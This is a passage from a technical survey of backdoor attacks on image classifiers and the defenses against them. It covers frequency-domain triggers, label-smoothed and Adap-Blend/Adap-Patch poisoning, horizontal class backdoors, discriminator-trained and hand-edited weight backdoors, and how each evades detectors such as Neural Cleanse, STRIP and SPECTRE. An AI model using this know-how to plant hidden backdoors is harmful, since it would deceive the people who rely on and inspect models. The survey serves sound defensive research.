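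With 10% of the whole training set poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and 100% on a set of celebrity faces. With 2% poisoned, it was still above 95% on both. The attacker doesn't need the victim's images to train the encoder. An encoder trained on the faces gave an ASR of 99.4% on ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet gave 99.5% on the faces.

On ImageNet, the largest change the "invisible" triggers made to a pixel was about 83 levels, compared with 23 for a faint blended pattern. Li and colleagues still found the blended pattern easier to see, especially on dark backgrounds, so the size of a change is only a rough guide to its visibility.

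Li and colleagues also tested whether a trigger made for one image works on another. It worked 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on the face dataset. They suggest that the face triggers generalize because faces have similar features. Although the face triggers have different pixel patterns, almost any of them would work as a common trigger for the whole dataset.

Even so, Neural Cleanse gave the attack a lower anomaly index than it gave BadNets or the blended attack, and the patterns it recovered were meaningless. The triggered faces did share a common pattern, which Neural Cleanse probably missed because the trigger covers the whole image. STRIP also separated triggered images from clean ones less well than it did for the two older attacks. After the defender pruned 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, the attack's ASR was still above 95%, while the blended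 attack's had fallen below 10%.

### What the triggers still have in common

In the MM-BD paper, Wang and colleagues accept that the input-aware attack can bypass defenses that assume a common pattern "in the input space". But the classifier gives all the triggered images the same answer, so the network has to turn the triggers into something similar by the time it computes the logits, however different they look as pixels. A defender can look for that similarity inside the network or in its outputs.

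An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They put triggers on 1,000 images of random noise, and the networks assigned nearly all of them to the target class. The images contained no objects to recognize, so the networks must have been responding to something the triggers share, presumably the hidden string.

MM-BD detects backdoors from the classifier's outputs. For each class, the defender starts from several random inputs and changes them to maximize the margin, the gap between that class's logit and the next highest one. A class with an abnormally large maximum margin is probably the target of a backdoor. The defender doesn't need any clean images or assumptions about the kind of trigger.

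Wang and colleagues claim this signature only for attacks with a sufficiently high ASR. Shared features may also be hard to separate from the features of the target class, so a particular defense may fail to find them. When Nguyen and Tran applied Spectral Signatures to 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,172 warped ones, the scores of the two groups overlapped completely.

### Triggers in the frequency domain

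A mathematical transform can describe an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail. Changing the strength of one wave changes many pixels slightly, so an attacker can spread a faint trigger over the whole image. In FIBA, an attack designed for medical images, the attacker replaces the central part of an image's frequency map with that of another image. In DUBA, the attacker embeds the trigger with one transform and smooths it with two others, so that it is faint in both the pixels and the frequencies.

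The smoothing is there because a trigger that is hard to see can be obvious in the frequency map. In *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that learns to recognize such traces from examples of known triggers. On sets of traffic signs and animal photographs, it caught at least 98.8% of images with triggers from FIBA, BppAttack, BadNets and Li and colleagues' attack, but only 6.1% and 4.4%, respectively, of WaNet's images. Bending an image evidently leaves much less of a trace in the frequencies than rounding its colours does.

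3S-Attack aims to make its trigger hard to detect in pixels, frequencies and features at once. The attacker tampers with the victim's training only by poisoning the data, but needs a surrogate model trained on clean data from the victim's training set. They use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions a network relies on, to mask out the other regions of an image from the target class. They then compare the frequencies of the full image with those of the masked one. The attacker assumes that the frequencies that hardly change represent the features of the class, and uses their strengths as the trigger.

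To poison another image, the attacker moves those frequencies part of the way toward the trigger's values:

$$F'_x(k) = (1-\alpha)\,F_x(k) + \alpha\,F_t(k)$$

$F_x(k)$ and $F_t(k)$ are the strengths of frequency $k$ in the image and in the trigger. If $F_x(k)$ is 40, $F_t(k)$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the new strength is 58. The published algorithm swaps the two weights, which contradicts the paper's description of $\alpha$. The attacker then converts the result back to pixels, limits how much each pixel can change, and gives the image the target label.

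The ASR ranged from 89.3% on CIFAR-10 to 97.4% on the animal photographs. The evidence for hiding in pixels is reasonable. On two standard similarity measures, the poisoned images were closer to the originals than those of WaNet and the other attacks compared, except that BppAttack scored slightly better on one measure for the animal photographs. Hiding in frequencies also worked against the detector, which flagged 1.5% of the triggered traffic signs and 1.0% of the triggered animals. The detector seems to have flagged clean traffic signs just as often. But Yin and colleagues don't report training it on examples of their own trigger, which a defender who knew about the attack would do.

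The claim that the attack hides in feature space doesn't hold up. Fine-pruning failed, because clean accuracy fell before the ASR did. But Activation Clustering identified the target class on both datasets, because that class split into two groups more cleanly than any other. An attack that hides in feature space has to prevent that split. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this result and say that evading Activation Clustering without access to training remains extremely difficult. They also call theirs the first attack to hide in features by poisoning alone, but the hidden-trigger attack of 2019 had already done so against Spectral Signatures, for victims who keep a known pretrained network.

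Neural Cleanse caught the attack on the traffic signs but missed it on the animals, where the target class had an index of 1.73 and a clean class had 1.65. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network sometimes learns small pixel patterns that recur in all the poisoned images. This is plausible because the attacker pulls the same frequencies toward the same values every time. STRIP couldn't separate triggered images from clean ones on either dataset.

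The comparison with other attacks is less reliable. Yin and colleagues leave out BppAttack on handwritten digits because they say it can't produce working poison there, but its inventors reported a 99.8% ASR on the same dataset. The WaNet figures they list, 93.36% on CIFAR-10 and 98.31% on traffic signs, are identical to those Nguyen and Tran gave for the harder all-to-all task, so the table may understate WaNet's ASR for a single target class.

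3S-Attack also relies on wrong labels. A careful label review could therefore expose the poisoned images, however well the trigger is hidden.

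## Weakening the link between trigger and target class

In the basic attack, the model assigns any image with the trigger to the target class, whatever else the image shows. Many defenses depend on this strict rule. STRIP and Neural Cleanse do so directly, while Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures rely on the separate cluster that the rule tends to produce in feature space. An attacker can loosen the rule by changing the poisoned data, even with a plain, visible trigger and no control over training.

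### Changing only some of the labels

An attack succeeds when the target class has the highest probability. A probability of 0.55 works as well as 0.999, but ordinary poisoning pushes the network toward 0.999 because every triggered image has the target label. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* that many defenses detect this overconfidence. In their attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an image, then changes its label to the target class with probability $p$ and otherwise keeps the true label. If 60% of similar triggered images are labeled "bird", the network should learn to give "bird" a probability of about 0.6.

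The attacker sets $p$ separately for each image, using a surrogate trained on clean data. If $\alpha$ is the surrogate's probability that the clean image belongs to the target class, and $\beta$ is the probability the attacker wants the victim to give that class when the trigger is present, then

$$\beta = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

The attacker sets $\beta$ slightly above the surrogate's highest class probability, capped at 0.6. For $\beta = 0.6$, an image that looks nothing like the target class ($\alpha = 0$) needs $p = 0.6$, while a borderline image ($\alpha = 0.5$) needs $p = 0.2$.

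One such pattern may be too weak to use alone, so the attacker plants several and puts more than one on the image at test time. Suppose, for illustration, that the network's log-odds for "bird" are −5 on a clean photograph of a dog, and that each pattern adds 3. Log-odds of $z$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so one pattern raises the log-odds to −2 (a probability of 0.12), two raise them to +1 (0.73), and three raise them to +4 (0.98). A defender who recovers one of the patterns would find that it rarely changes a prediction on its own.

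Peng and colleagues use a different rule, in which each pattern is a separate chance of relabeling:

$$\beta_k = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and $p = 0.6$, one to four patterns give 0.60, 0.84, 0.94 and 0.97. The rule is a guess about how the network generalizes, because the attacker picks the images for each pattern independently and few are picked twice. In the experiments, one pattern usually gave the target class an average probability of about 50%, so a single pattern was stronger than in the illustration. Two patterns were usually enough for what the paper calls an acceptable ASR.

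With all four patterns on the image, ASR dropped little, if at all, compared with the ordinary attack. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 99.9% to 98.8% for a BadNets-style patch and from 100.0% to 94.3% for a faint wave pattern, and rose slightly for WaNet's warp. Each pattern was on 1% of the training set, while the ordinary attack used one pattern on 4%.

STRIP did much worse against the smoothed attack. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, it missed 0.2% of triggered traffic signs in the ordinary patch attack and 98.9% in the smoothed one. On CIFAR-10 it missed 97.1% even in the ordinary attack, because many clean images also had low entropy, so that dataset shows little about smoothing. Peng and colleagues don't say how many patterns the images in this test carried. That matters because each added pattern makes the network more confident and should make triggered images easier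 for STRIP to detect.

The evidence that smoothing evades Neural Cleanse is weaker. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that minimizes the sum of patch size and a classification loss. With smoothing, the attacker's own pattern leaves that loss high, so the search settles on a larger patch. Smoothing lowered the anomaly index for the patch attack from 5.75 to 3.93 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.94 to 3.83 on traffic signs, but both values are still well above the usual detection threshold of 2. It did bring the index for the wave pattern and the warp on traffic signs below 2.

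*LSP Framework* (2024) targets the same weakness in trigger reverse-engineering by writing the lower confidence into the label. The attacker gives the target class a logit above 1 and every other class a logit of 1, then applies softmax. With ten classes and a target logit of 3, the label gives the target class 0.45 and each other class 0.06. Most datasets can store only one class name per image, so Peng and colleagues use random relabeling instead.

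### Blurring the clusters in feature space

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, also leave true labels on some triggered images, but do so to defeat defenses that look for clusters. They suggest that poisoned images form a cluster for two reasons. First, the network learns a very strong response to the trigger to override the features of a dog. Second, it learns the trigger as a separate shortcut that doesn't depend on those features, so training does not push it to represent triggered dogs and genuine birds in the same way.

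In the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks, the attacker puts the trigger on images from all classes but gives only some of them the target label, leaving the true label on the rest. The attacker also uses weaker or partial triggers in the training data and saves the full trigger for test time. In Adap-Blend, each triggered training image gets a random half of the 16 pieces of a faint pattern, and half of these images keep their true labels. In Adap-Patch, each triggered training image gets one of four semi-transparent patches, and two-thirds of these images keep their true labels. At test time, the Adap-Patch attacker uses two opaque patches together.

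A rough calculation shows why this can work. Suppose again that a clean dog has log-odds of −5 for "bird". If half of the dogs with a partial trigger are labeled "bird" and half "dog", the network fits those labels best by raising the log-odds to 0, a push of 5. An ordinary attack trains the network to predict "bird" confidently, which might take a push of 10. If distance in feature space is proportional to the push, the poisoned images move half as far as in an ordinary attack. The full trigger has twice as many pieces, so at test time it could still give a push of 10, for a "bird" probability of 0.99.

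A network can also learn each random label individually, but to tell a triggered dog photo labeled "bird" from one labeled "dog", it has to use details of the photos. Qi and colleagues therefore expect the features of poisoned images to mix the trigger with the image's own content. These features should also be more scattered, because different images carry different pieces of the trigger.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, each attack gave 150 triggered images the target label, or 0.3% of the training set. Adap-Blend added another 150 triggered images with their true labels, and Adap-Patch added 300. Adap-Blend had an ASR of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary blended attack, and Adap-Patch had 97.5%, compared with 99.9% for BadNets. Clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the 92.0% reached by a network trained without poison.

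The strongest defense in the test was SPECTRE, a successor to Spectral Signatures that uses robust statistics. It removed at least 96.4% of the mislabeled poison in all six older attacks, but only 6.9% in Adap-Blend and none in Adap-Patch. After the defender retrained on the remaining data, Adap-Blend still had an ASR of 69.0% and Adap-Patch 94.8%. Spectral Signatures removed 13.3% of the poison in Adap-Blend and 10.0% in Adap-Patch, which was better than chance because it removed 4.5% of the clean images.

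Activation Clustering found no poison in either attack, but it also found none in the ordinary blended attack. Splitting the class into two groups may not isolate the poisoned images when there are so few of them. With twice as much poison in the blended attack, Activation Clustering found 85.3% of it.

The next table shows what the images with true labels cost Adap-Blend. The number of mislabeled images is always 150.

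| Triggered images with true labels | ASR without a defense | Mislabeled poison SPECTRE removed | ASR after SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

In the last two rows, SPECTRE removed no poison, yet the ASR changed by six to eight points after retraining. Differences of that size are probably due to chance, even though each figure is an average of three runs. The ASR of these attacks was also unstable in measurements from 2026.

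Both changes to the data are necessary. When the attacker used the same full trigger in training and at test time, Adap-Blend's ASR fell to 52.1% and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the poison. Qi and colleagues also compared Adap-Patch with a version that used the same patches but no true-label images. Adding those images lowered the ASR only from 100.0% to 98.8%, and reduced the share of poison that SPECTRE removed from 94.7% to zero.

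Too little or too much poison also weakens the attacks. Adap-Blend's ASR was only 18.1% with 50 mislabeled images, while with 1,000 the defenses began to work again because the trigger was too common for the network to treat as a weak signal. Results varied with the architecture as well. On a VGG-16, Spectral Signatures found more than half of the poison in both attacks, and the ASR of Adap-Patch was 63.6%.

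Defenses that don't look for clusters did better, at least against Adap-Patch. Neural Cleanse, followed by training the network to ignore the recovered trigger, lowered Adap-Patch's ASR to 2.2% but left Adap-Blend's at 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains the network to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean images, lowered the ASR to 19.5% for Adap-Patch and 9.5% for Adap-Blend, but also cut clean accuracy to about 81%. Used to filter incoming images, STRIP caught 99.9% of Adap-Patch's triggered images and 7.4% of Adap-Blend's, while rejecting 10% of clean ones. The weakened triggers hide the poison in the training set, but the attacker still needs a strong trigger at test time. Using a weaker one with Adap-Patch lowered STRIP's detection rate to 5.3%, but the ASR was then only 25.6%.

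### One trigger with several target classes

In the all-to-all attack, the attacker relabels each poisoned image as the next class. The trigger always causes an error, but it has no single target class for Neural Cleanse to find. The attack can also confuse STRIP, because blending in another image may change which object the network recognizes and therefore which class it outputs.

The attack success rate is somewhat lower, and the attacker has less choice. An attacker who wants a particular output, such as "speed limit", can get it from inputs of only one source class.

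Defenders can respond by searching every pair of source and target classes, as Xiang and colleagues do. This requires 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 classes of a standard traffic-sign set. Defenders who have the training data can also use Activation Clustering, which worked well against this attack on MNIST.

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng et al., 2025) tested a smaller version in which one trigger sends two source classes to two different target classes. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 97.5%, compared with 99.8% for a single target, but clean accuracy was 77.9% instead of 86.4%, a drop that a user would probably notice. The reported precision and F1 scores imply that STRIP caught about 99% of triggered images when there was one target and 5% when there were two. But when the attacker also added triggered images with their true labels, STRIP again caught about 95%. This return to high detection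 is hard to explain if the attack works by confusing STRIP, so this single set of results shouldn't carry much weight.

### A trigger that works only with a smile or in the rain

Even in the all-to-all attack, the trigger works on any image from a given class. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, remove this regularity. Their backdoor needs both the trigger and an ordinary feature that some images in many classes share, such as a smile in a face or rain on a traffic sign. The feature has nothing to do with the classifier's task. If $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger, $y$ its true class and $t$ the target class, the attacker wants

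$$f(T(x)) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } x \text{ has the feature} \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and correct answers on all images without the trigger. An attacker who can only poison data puts the trigger on smiling faces and relabels them as the target person, then puts it on unsmiling faces and leaves their labels alone. An attacker who controls training can add terms to the loss that enforce each case.

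Poisoning alone gave an ASR of 98.9% on traffic signs when the trigger was a white square and the feature was simulated rain. The classifier also assigned 1.1% of signs with the square but no rain to the target class. On faces, with a smile as the feature, the ASR was 92.6%, and the trigger caused false activations on 9.6% of unsmiling faces. When the attacker controlled training, the ASR for smiles rose to 99.2% and false activations fell to 0.4%.

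These ASRs count only images that have the feature. If one face in five is smiling, the poisoning-only trigger works on 0.2 × 92.6% + 0.8 × 9.6%, or about 26% of all faces. This hinders a defender searching for a pattern that works on most images, but it also limits the attacker, who can rely on the trigger only when the image has the feature, such as a smile or rain.

The poisoning attack needs a lot of poisoned data. The traffic-sign result used a poisoning rate of 12% of the whole set, and half of the poisoned images were mislabeled. In a set of 39,209 images, that puts about 2,350 mislabeled images into one class, when the average class has about 900 images. Anyone who counted the images in each class might notice. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the ASR was still about 92%, but at 1% it fell to 72.4%, and the trigger falsely activated on 21.5% of the signs without rain.

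Ma and colleagues tested eleven defenses, most of them on traffic signs and faces.

| Defense | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | Missed every backdoored model |
| ABS, which looks for a few neurons that control the output | Failed under both kinds of attacker |
| MNTD, a classifier trained to recognize backdoored networks | Little better than guessing |
| MM-BD | Caught 7 of 10 models, then none of 10 when the attacker held the ASR near 90% |
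| Fine-pruning | Lowered the ASR only after pruning almost 90% of neurons in one layer, when clean accuracy had already dropped too far |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Left an ASR above 99% with 5% of the clean data and about 92% with all of it |
| MOTH, which retrains the network against recovered triggers | Left an ASR between 0% and 97%; in the 0% case, clean accuracy fell to 47.4% |
| STRIP | Missed at least 99.5% of triggered signs and 63% to 67% of triggered faces while rejecting 5% of clean images |
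| Februus, which removes the image region that most influences the prediction | Left an ASR of 85% to 99.8% |
| SCAn, which tests whether a class contains two groups of features | Missed 62% to 90% of poisoned datasets |
| Beatrix, which compares finer statistics of the features | Missed 71% to 100%, except in one face test where it had too few clean images to be reliable |

The paper's conclusion that none of the eleven defenses is robust is fair, but some of them did reduce the threat. MOTH roughly halved the ASR on faces, though it also lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 12 points. To evade MM-BD completely, the attacker had to accept a lower ASR. The tests don't include Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures or SPECTRE, which would be useful comparisons because one class contains a large amount of mislabeled poison.

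As a defense, Ma and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among models trained by several independent parties, because one attacker's trigger shouldn't work on another party's model. They also suggest that users who train on collected data use training methods designed to suppress backdoors. The paper doesn't test either suggestion.

### Following an input through the layers

TED-LaST, a defense by Mo and colleagues, checks each input as it reaches the trained model. It extends their earlier method, TED (topological evolution dynamics), which assumes that the network must at some point switch from representing a triggered dog as a dog to representing it as a bird, a switch that isn't needed for a real bird.

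The defender keeps a set of clean, labeled images and runs them through the network along with the new input $x$. At each layer $l$, the defender sorts the clean images by how close their activations are to those of $x$, and notes the position of the first one that belongs to the class the network finally predicts. This position is the rank $K_l(x)$. The ranks from all $N$ layers form a list:

$$\mathrm{TED}(x) = [K_1(x), K_2(x), \ldots, K_N(x)]$$

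As a made-up example, a real bird might have ranks of 3, 1, 2, 1 and 1 in a five-layer network, because some other bird is always nearby. A triggered dog that the network calls a bird might have 40, 35, 12, 2 and 1. Adding up the changes between neighbouring layers gives a measure of how far the input has travelled:

$$\mathrm{CTD}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} |K_{l+1}(x) - K_l(x)|$$

The bird scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4 and the dog scores 5 + 23 + 10 + 1 = 39. In the original TED, the defender trains one outlier detector on the rank lists of clean images from all classes and flags inputs whose rank lists are outliers.

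Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch weaken TED because their triggered images follow paths closer to those of clean images. Normal paths also differ between classes, so a detector trained on all classes accepts a wide range of paths. A triggered dog image classified as a bird may follow a path that is unusual for birds but normal for trucks. In TED-LaST, the defender therefore trains a separate detector for each class and compares an input only with clean images that the network puts in the same class. In an ablation, adding images from one unrelated class made the detector noticeably worse.

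The other change gives some layers more weight. In layers where the classes overlap, even clean images have erratic ranks, which can hide a small deviation. The defender measures how well each layer separates a class from the rest by linking every image to its nearest neighbours and calculating the modularity of the resulting graph:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[\frac{E_i}{m} - \left(\frac{k_i}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

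The two groups are the images predicted to be in the class and all other images. Here $m$ is the number of links, $E_i$ is the number inside group $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of link ends attached to its members. If there are 100 links, with 45 inside each group and 10 between them, $Q = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. If only 25 were inside each group, as expected by chance, $Q$ would be 0. The defender rescales the modularity values so that the layer with the lowest gets a weight of 0 and the layer with the highest gets 1, then multiplies each rank by its layer's weight.

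The detector for each class uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the weighted rank lists of clean images vary, then scores how unusual a new list is. The defender sets the threshold so that about 5% of clean inputs exceed it.

Mo and colleagues tested TED-LaST on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images from each dataset. The table shows the share of triggered images that each method caught, calculated from their precision and F1 scores. Like Adap-Blend, the last two attacks use true-label images and partial triggers, but they have more than one target class. In the last attack, the strength of the trigger also affects which target class the network predicts.

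| Attack | TED | TED-LaST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 57% | 93% |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 91% |
| Adap-Blend, traffic signs | 96% | 97% |
| Adap-Patch, traffic signs | 45% | 99.9% |
| Target depends on source class, CIFAR-10 | 54% | 89% |
| Target depends on source class and trigger strength, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 85% |

The improvement is large on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs the original TED already did well against every attack except Adap-Patch. The attacks with several targets also had an ASR of only 79.0% and 84.1% on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy around 79%, so their extra complexity hurt their performance even before any defense was applied. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, TED-LaST's F1 scores were between 87.1% and 98.1%.

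The comparison with other defenses is less certain. By the same calculation, STRIP caught about 1% of Adap-Patch's triggered images on CIFAR-10 in Mo and colleagues' tests, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it caught 99.9%. Qi and colleagues allowed STRIP to reject 10% of clean images and Mo and colleagues aimed for 5%, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of test-time patches may explain more of it, since it greatly changed STRIP's results in the earlier paper.

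A precision of about 94% also depends on half of the test images having triggers. If only 10 of 10,000 inputs had one, TED-LaST would catch about nine of them and also flag about 500 clean inputs. Someone would have to review the flagged inputs, or the system would have to withhold its answer for one clean input in twenty. The defender also needs 200 clean, labeled images per class, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 8,600 for the traffic signs.

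The main experiments include no attack optimized against TED-LaST. An attacker who controls training could try to keep triggered images close to the target class from the first layers on, although the network would then have to recognize the trigger in its early layers, where it has less of the image to work with. The experiments also leave out the label-smoothed attack and the horizontal class backdoor. TED-LaST might do better against the horizontal class backdoor than Neural Cleanse did, because it doesn't need the trigger to work on most images. If the network assigns a smiling face to the wrong person, the face's representation still has to move from one class to another as it passes through the layers.

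## Hiding the backdoor in features and weights

An attacker who only supplies data can weaken the link between trigger and target class, but cannot choose how the victim's network represents a triggered image. An attacker who controls training can influence that representation by adding a term to the loss. An attacker who edits the finished weights can build a backdoor that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. This attacker needs no role in training, because anyone can download a public model, change a few of its weights and republish it.

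### Training against a discriminator

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures work because triggered images and genuine images of the target class have different features. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, train the classifier to remove that difference. They treat the classifier as two parts, where $H$ computes an image's features and $C$ turns the features into class probabilities. A second small network, the discriminator $D$, receives only the features and guesses whether the image had a trigger. It trains to minimize its own loss $L_D$, while the classifier trains to minimize

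$$L\big(C(H(x)),\, y\big) - \lambda\, L_D\big(D(H(x)),\, B(x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the label in the poisoned data, and $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's total loss falls as the discriminator's loss rises. If the discriminator gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.01. If it can only guess, with a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. With $\lambda = 5$, the first case lowers the classifier's total loss by only 0.05, and the second lowers it by about 3.5.

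Together, the two goals push the features of a dog image with the trigger toward those of genuine bird images. $C$ classifies from the features alone and must still output "bird", so the features that produce this output and also fool $D$ are those of a real bird.

In the experiments, the attacker put a white square on 5% of all training images and relabeled them. The table shows how much of the poison remained after Spectral Signatures filtered the data, and the ASR after retraining on the filtered data. Because the defense removes a fixed share of the target class, the table also shows how much poison would remain if the same number of images were removed at random.

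| Network and data | Poison left, ordinary training | Poison left, with discriminator | Poison left by random removal | ASR after retraining, with discriminator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 63% | 54% | 97.3% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 47% | 54% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1% | 68% | 31% | 89.9% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 1% | 54% | 31% | 90.3% |

With ordinary training, the ASR after the defense was at most 1.5%. On the traffic signs, the defense did much worse against the discriminator attack than random removal would have. The poisoned images must have been less extreme than the clean ones, so the two groups of features still differed, but in a way this defense doesn't detect.

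Tan and Shokri scored Activation Clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split into clean and poisoned images and about 0 for a random one. The index was at least 0.979 with ordinary training, and the discriminator lowered it to between 0.001 and 0.642. They then removed the cluster with the larger share of poison, which a real defender would have to identify without help, and retrained. The ASR was still between 74.3% and 96.2%. Even the fairly good split with an index of 0.642 left enough poison to install the backdoor with an ASR of 74.3%.

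These tests make the two defenses look weaker than they are, because the defender takes the features from the attacker's network. In both defenses as published, the defender trains a network on the suspect data. That would remove nearly all the poison here, as the results for ordinary training show, since the poisoned data are the same. The discriminator therefore defeats a defender who holds the poisoned data but relies on the attacker's network to inspect it. A dishonest contractor who withholds the data doesn't need a discriminator to escape these defenses, but would find it more useful against defenses that examine the features of a finished model.

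Pruning is one of those. In the version that accompanies Neural Cleanse, the defender recovers the trigger and then removes neurons in order of how much the trigger changes their average activation. Tan and Shokri first built an attack against this rule alone. They trained the network to shrink the activations of the backdoor neurons while keeping its predictions the same. If a neuron averages 2 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, the difference is 8. If its activations are scaled down a thousandfold, the difference is 0.008, so the neuron is pruned late, and later layers can scale the signal back up. On traffic signs, pruning had removed the ordinary backdoor with about an 8% loss of accuracy. Against the new version, it removed useful neurons first, and the ASR went up.

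The discriminator attack also resisted pruning, though less completely. On CIFAR-10, the defender could remove the backdoor only by letting accuracy fall to 20%. Training the attack to resist pruning took over thirty times as many passes through the data as training it to evade the two filters.

### Measuring the gap between features

A discriminator that separates the two groups perfectly tells the classifier little about how far apart they are. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, use the Wasserstein distance for this purpose. It is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the points of one group to turn it into the other:

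$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u - v\|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the ways of pairing points from $P$ with points from $Q$. Suppose one feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on clean images. If triggered images give 7, 8 and 9, the distance is 6. If training moves them to 4, 5 and 6, the distance falls to 3, although a discriminator could still tell the groups apart every time. The attacker adds the distance to the loss, which again requires control of training.

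Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *DEFEAT*, compare a triggered image with its own clean version instead. They attach a small auxiliary classifier $h^{(l)}$ to each of several layers of a clean network and train these on clean images. While implanting the backdoor, the attacker penalizes

$$L_{lf} = \mathrm{mean}\Big(\sum_l \lambda^{(l)} \,\big|h^{(l)}(z^{(l)}_x) - h^{(l)}(z^{(l)}_{T(x)})\big|\Big)$$

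where $z^{(l)}_x$ and $z^{(l)}_{T(x)}$ are the activations at layer $l$ for the clean and the triggered image, and $\lambda^{(l)}$ is the weight given to that layer. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, the same for every image, which the attacker optimizes in turn with the classifier.

This penalty keeps the features of a triggered dog image dog-like through as many layers of the network as possible. That may help against a defense that compares an input with its clean version. But Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search among the images labeled "bird", where an image with dog features should stand out. Zhao and colleagues report no test against either defense.

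The reported tests favour DEFEAT. With 10% of the whole training set poisoned, its ASR was at least 98.8% on every dataset and architecture. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices below its detection threshold, and STRIP could hardly separate triggered from clean inputs on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. After pruning 95% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16, the ASR was still above 90%, while clean accuracy had fallen to about 60%. DEFEAT's clearest advantage over other attacks was against Neural Attention Distillation on ten ImageNet classes. Twenty rounds of distillation cut the ASR from 95.3% to 36.0% for WaNet and from 94.3% to 7.5% for BadNets, but only from 99.0% to 80.0% for DEFEAT.

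The experiments don't include a version without the penalty on features, so it is unclear how much of this the penalty explains. A faint pattern over the whole image can evade Neural Cleanse by itself, as Narcissus did. Zhao and colleagues also start from a pattern that already pushes a clean classifier toward the target class. They don't report its success rate on a network without a backdoor, so, as with LIRA, part of the ASR may not come from the backdoor.

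### Spreading the backdoor over many channels

Matching the features in one layer doesn't control which weights produce them. A small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so some channels (the outputs of single convolutional filters) may respond unusually steeply to changes in their input. A channel's Lipschitz constant $K$ measures the steepest possible response:

$$|F(u) - F(v)| \le K\,\|u - v\|$$

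In Lipschitz pruning, proposed by Zheng and colleagues in 2022, the defender calculates a bound on $K$ for each channel from the weights, without using any images, and removes the channels whose bound is far above the average for their layer. If the average is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the cutoff is three standard deviations above the average, the defender removes every channel with a bound above 1.6.

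Grond, an attack by Xu and colleagues (2025), targets this signal by limiting how far the backdoor concentrates in a few channels, so that no channel stands out enough to prune. Grond starts with clean-label poisoning, but supplying poisoned images isn't enough to carry out the attack, because the poison by itself doesn't control the weights. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) classes Grond as a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker may have full access to training. The correct labels help hide the attack only if someone inspects the training set.

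Spreading a backdoor across many channels is a sensible way to evade a defender who judges channels one at a time. The combined effect is still there, because the small changes must add up to enough to alter the prediction.

### Editing the weights by hand

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, describes how to insert a backdoor by editing a trained network's weights directly, without poisoned training. Using a small sample of images similar to the training data, the attacker looks for neurons that can be removed without reducing accuracy. They choose those whose activations differ most between clean and triggered images, and change the incoming weights until the two ranges of activations barely overlap. They do this layer by layer, then connect the chosen neurons to the logit of the target class. In a convolutional network, they can also replace a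 few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly wherever that pattern appears.

An attacker who edits the weights by hand can plan for a defense while building the backdoor. So that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, the attacker sets each chosen neuron's bias to keep the neuron's output close to zero on clean images. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and then passes back no gradient, so further training on clean images hardly changes its weights. To avoid suspicion, the attacker keeps the new weights within each layer's existing range.

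The handcrafted backdoors had an ASR of at least 96% on four datasets and lowered clean accuracy by less than about three percentage points. After fine-tuning, their ASR was between 88% and 100%, compared with 82% to 100% for backdoors made by poisoning. After fine-pruning on a dataset of house numbers, the handcrafted backdoors kept an ASR of 89% to 96%, better than the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, however, they kept only 81% to 90%, while the poisoned ones kept 93% to 98%. More control over the weights therefore didn't always make a backdoor harder to remove.

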